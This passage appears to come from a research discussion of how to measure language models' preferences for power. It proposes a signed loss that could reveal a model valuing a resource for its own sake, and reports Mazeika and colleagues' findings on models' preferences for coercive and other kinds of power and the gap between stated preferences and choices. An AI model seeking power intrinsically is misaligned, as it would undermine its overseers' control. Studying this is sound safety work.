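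The reported loss gives only the size of the mismatch, so a signed version could be useful. If a model rated a starting state such as having a large budget at 0.9 when the endings justified only 0.7, the surplus would be evidence that it valued the budget for its own sake.

Mazeika and colleagues also correlated the models' preferences with power, using labels for how much power each outcome would give an AI. Larger models tended to rank outcomes with coercive power lower, while their preference for other kinds of power was moderately positive and did not change with size. The labels describe general outcomes, such as becoming a senior executive, and are not calculated from any environment. Stated preferences also do not reliably predict choices. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, even the largest models gave their highest-utility answer only a little over 60% of the time.
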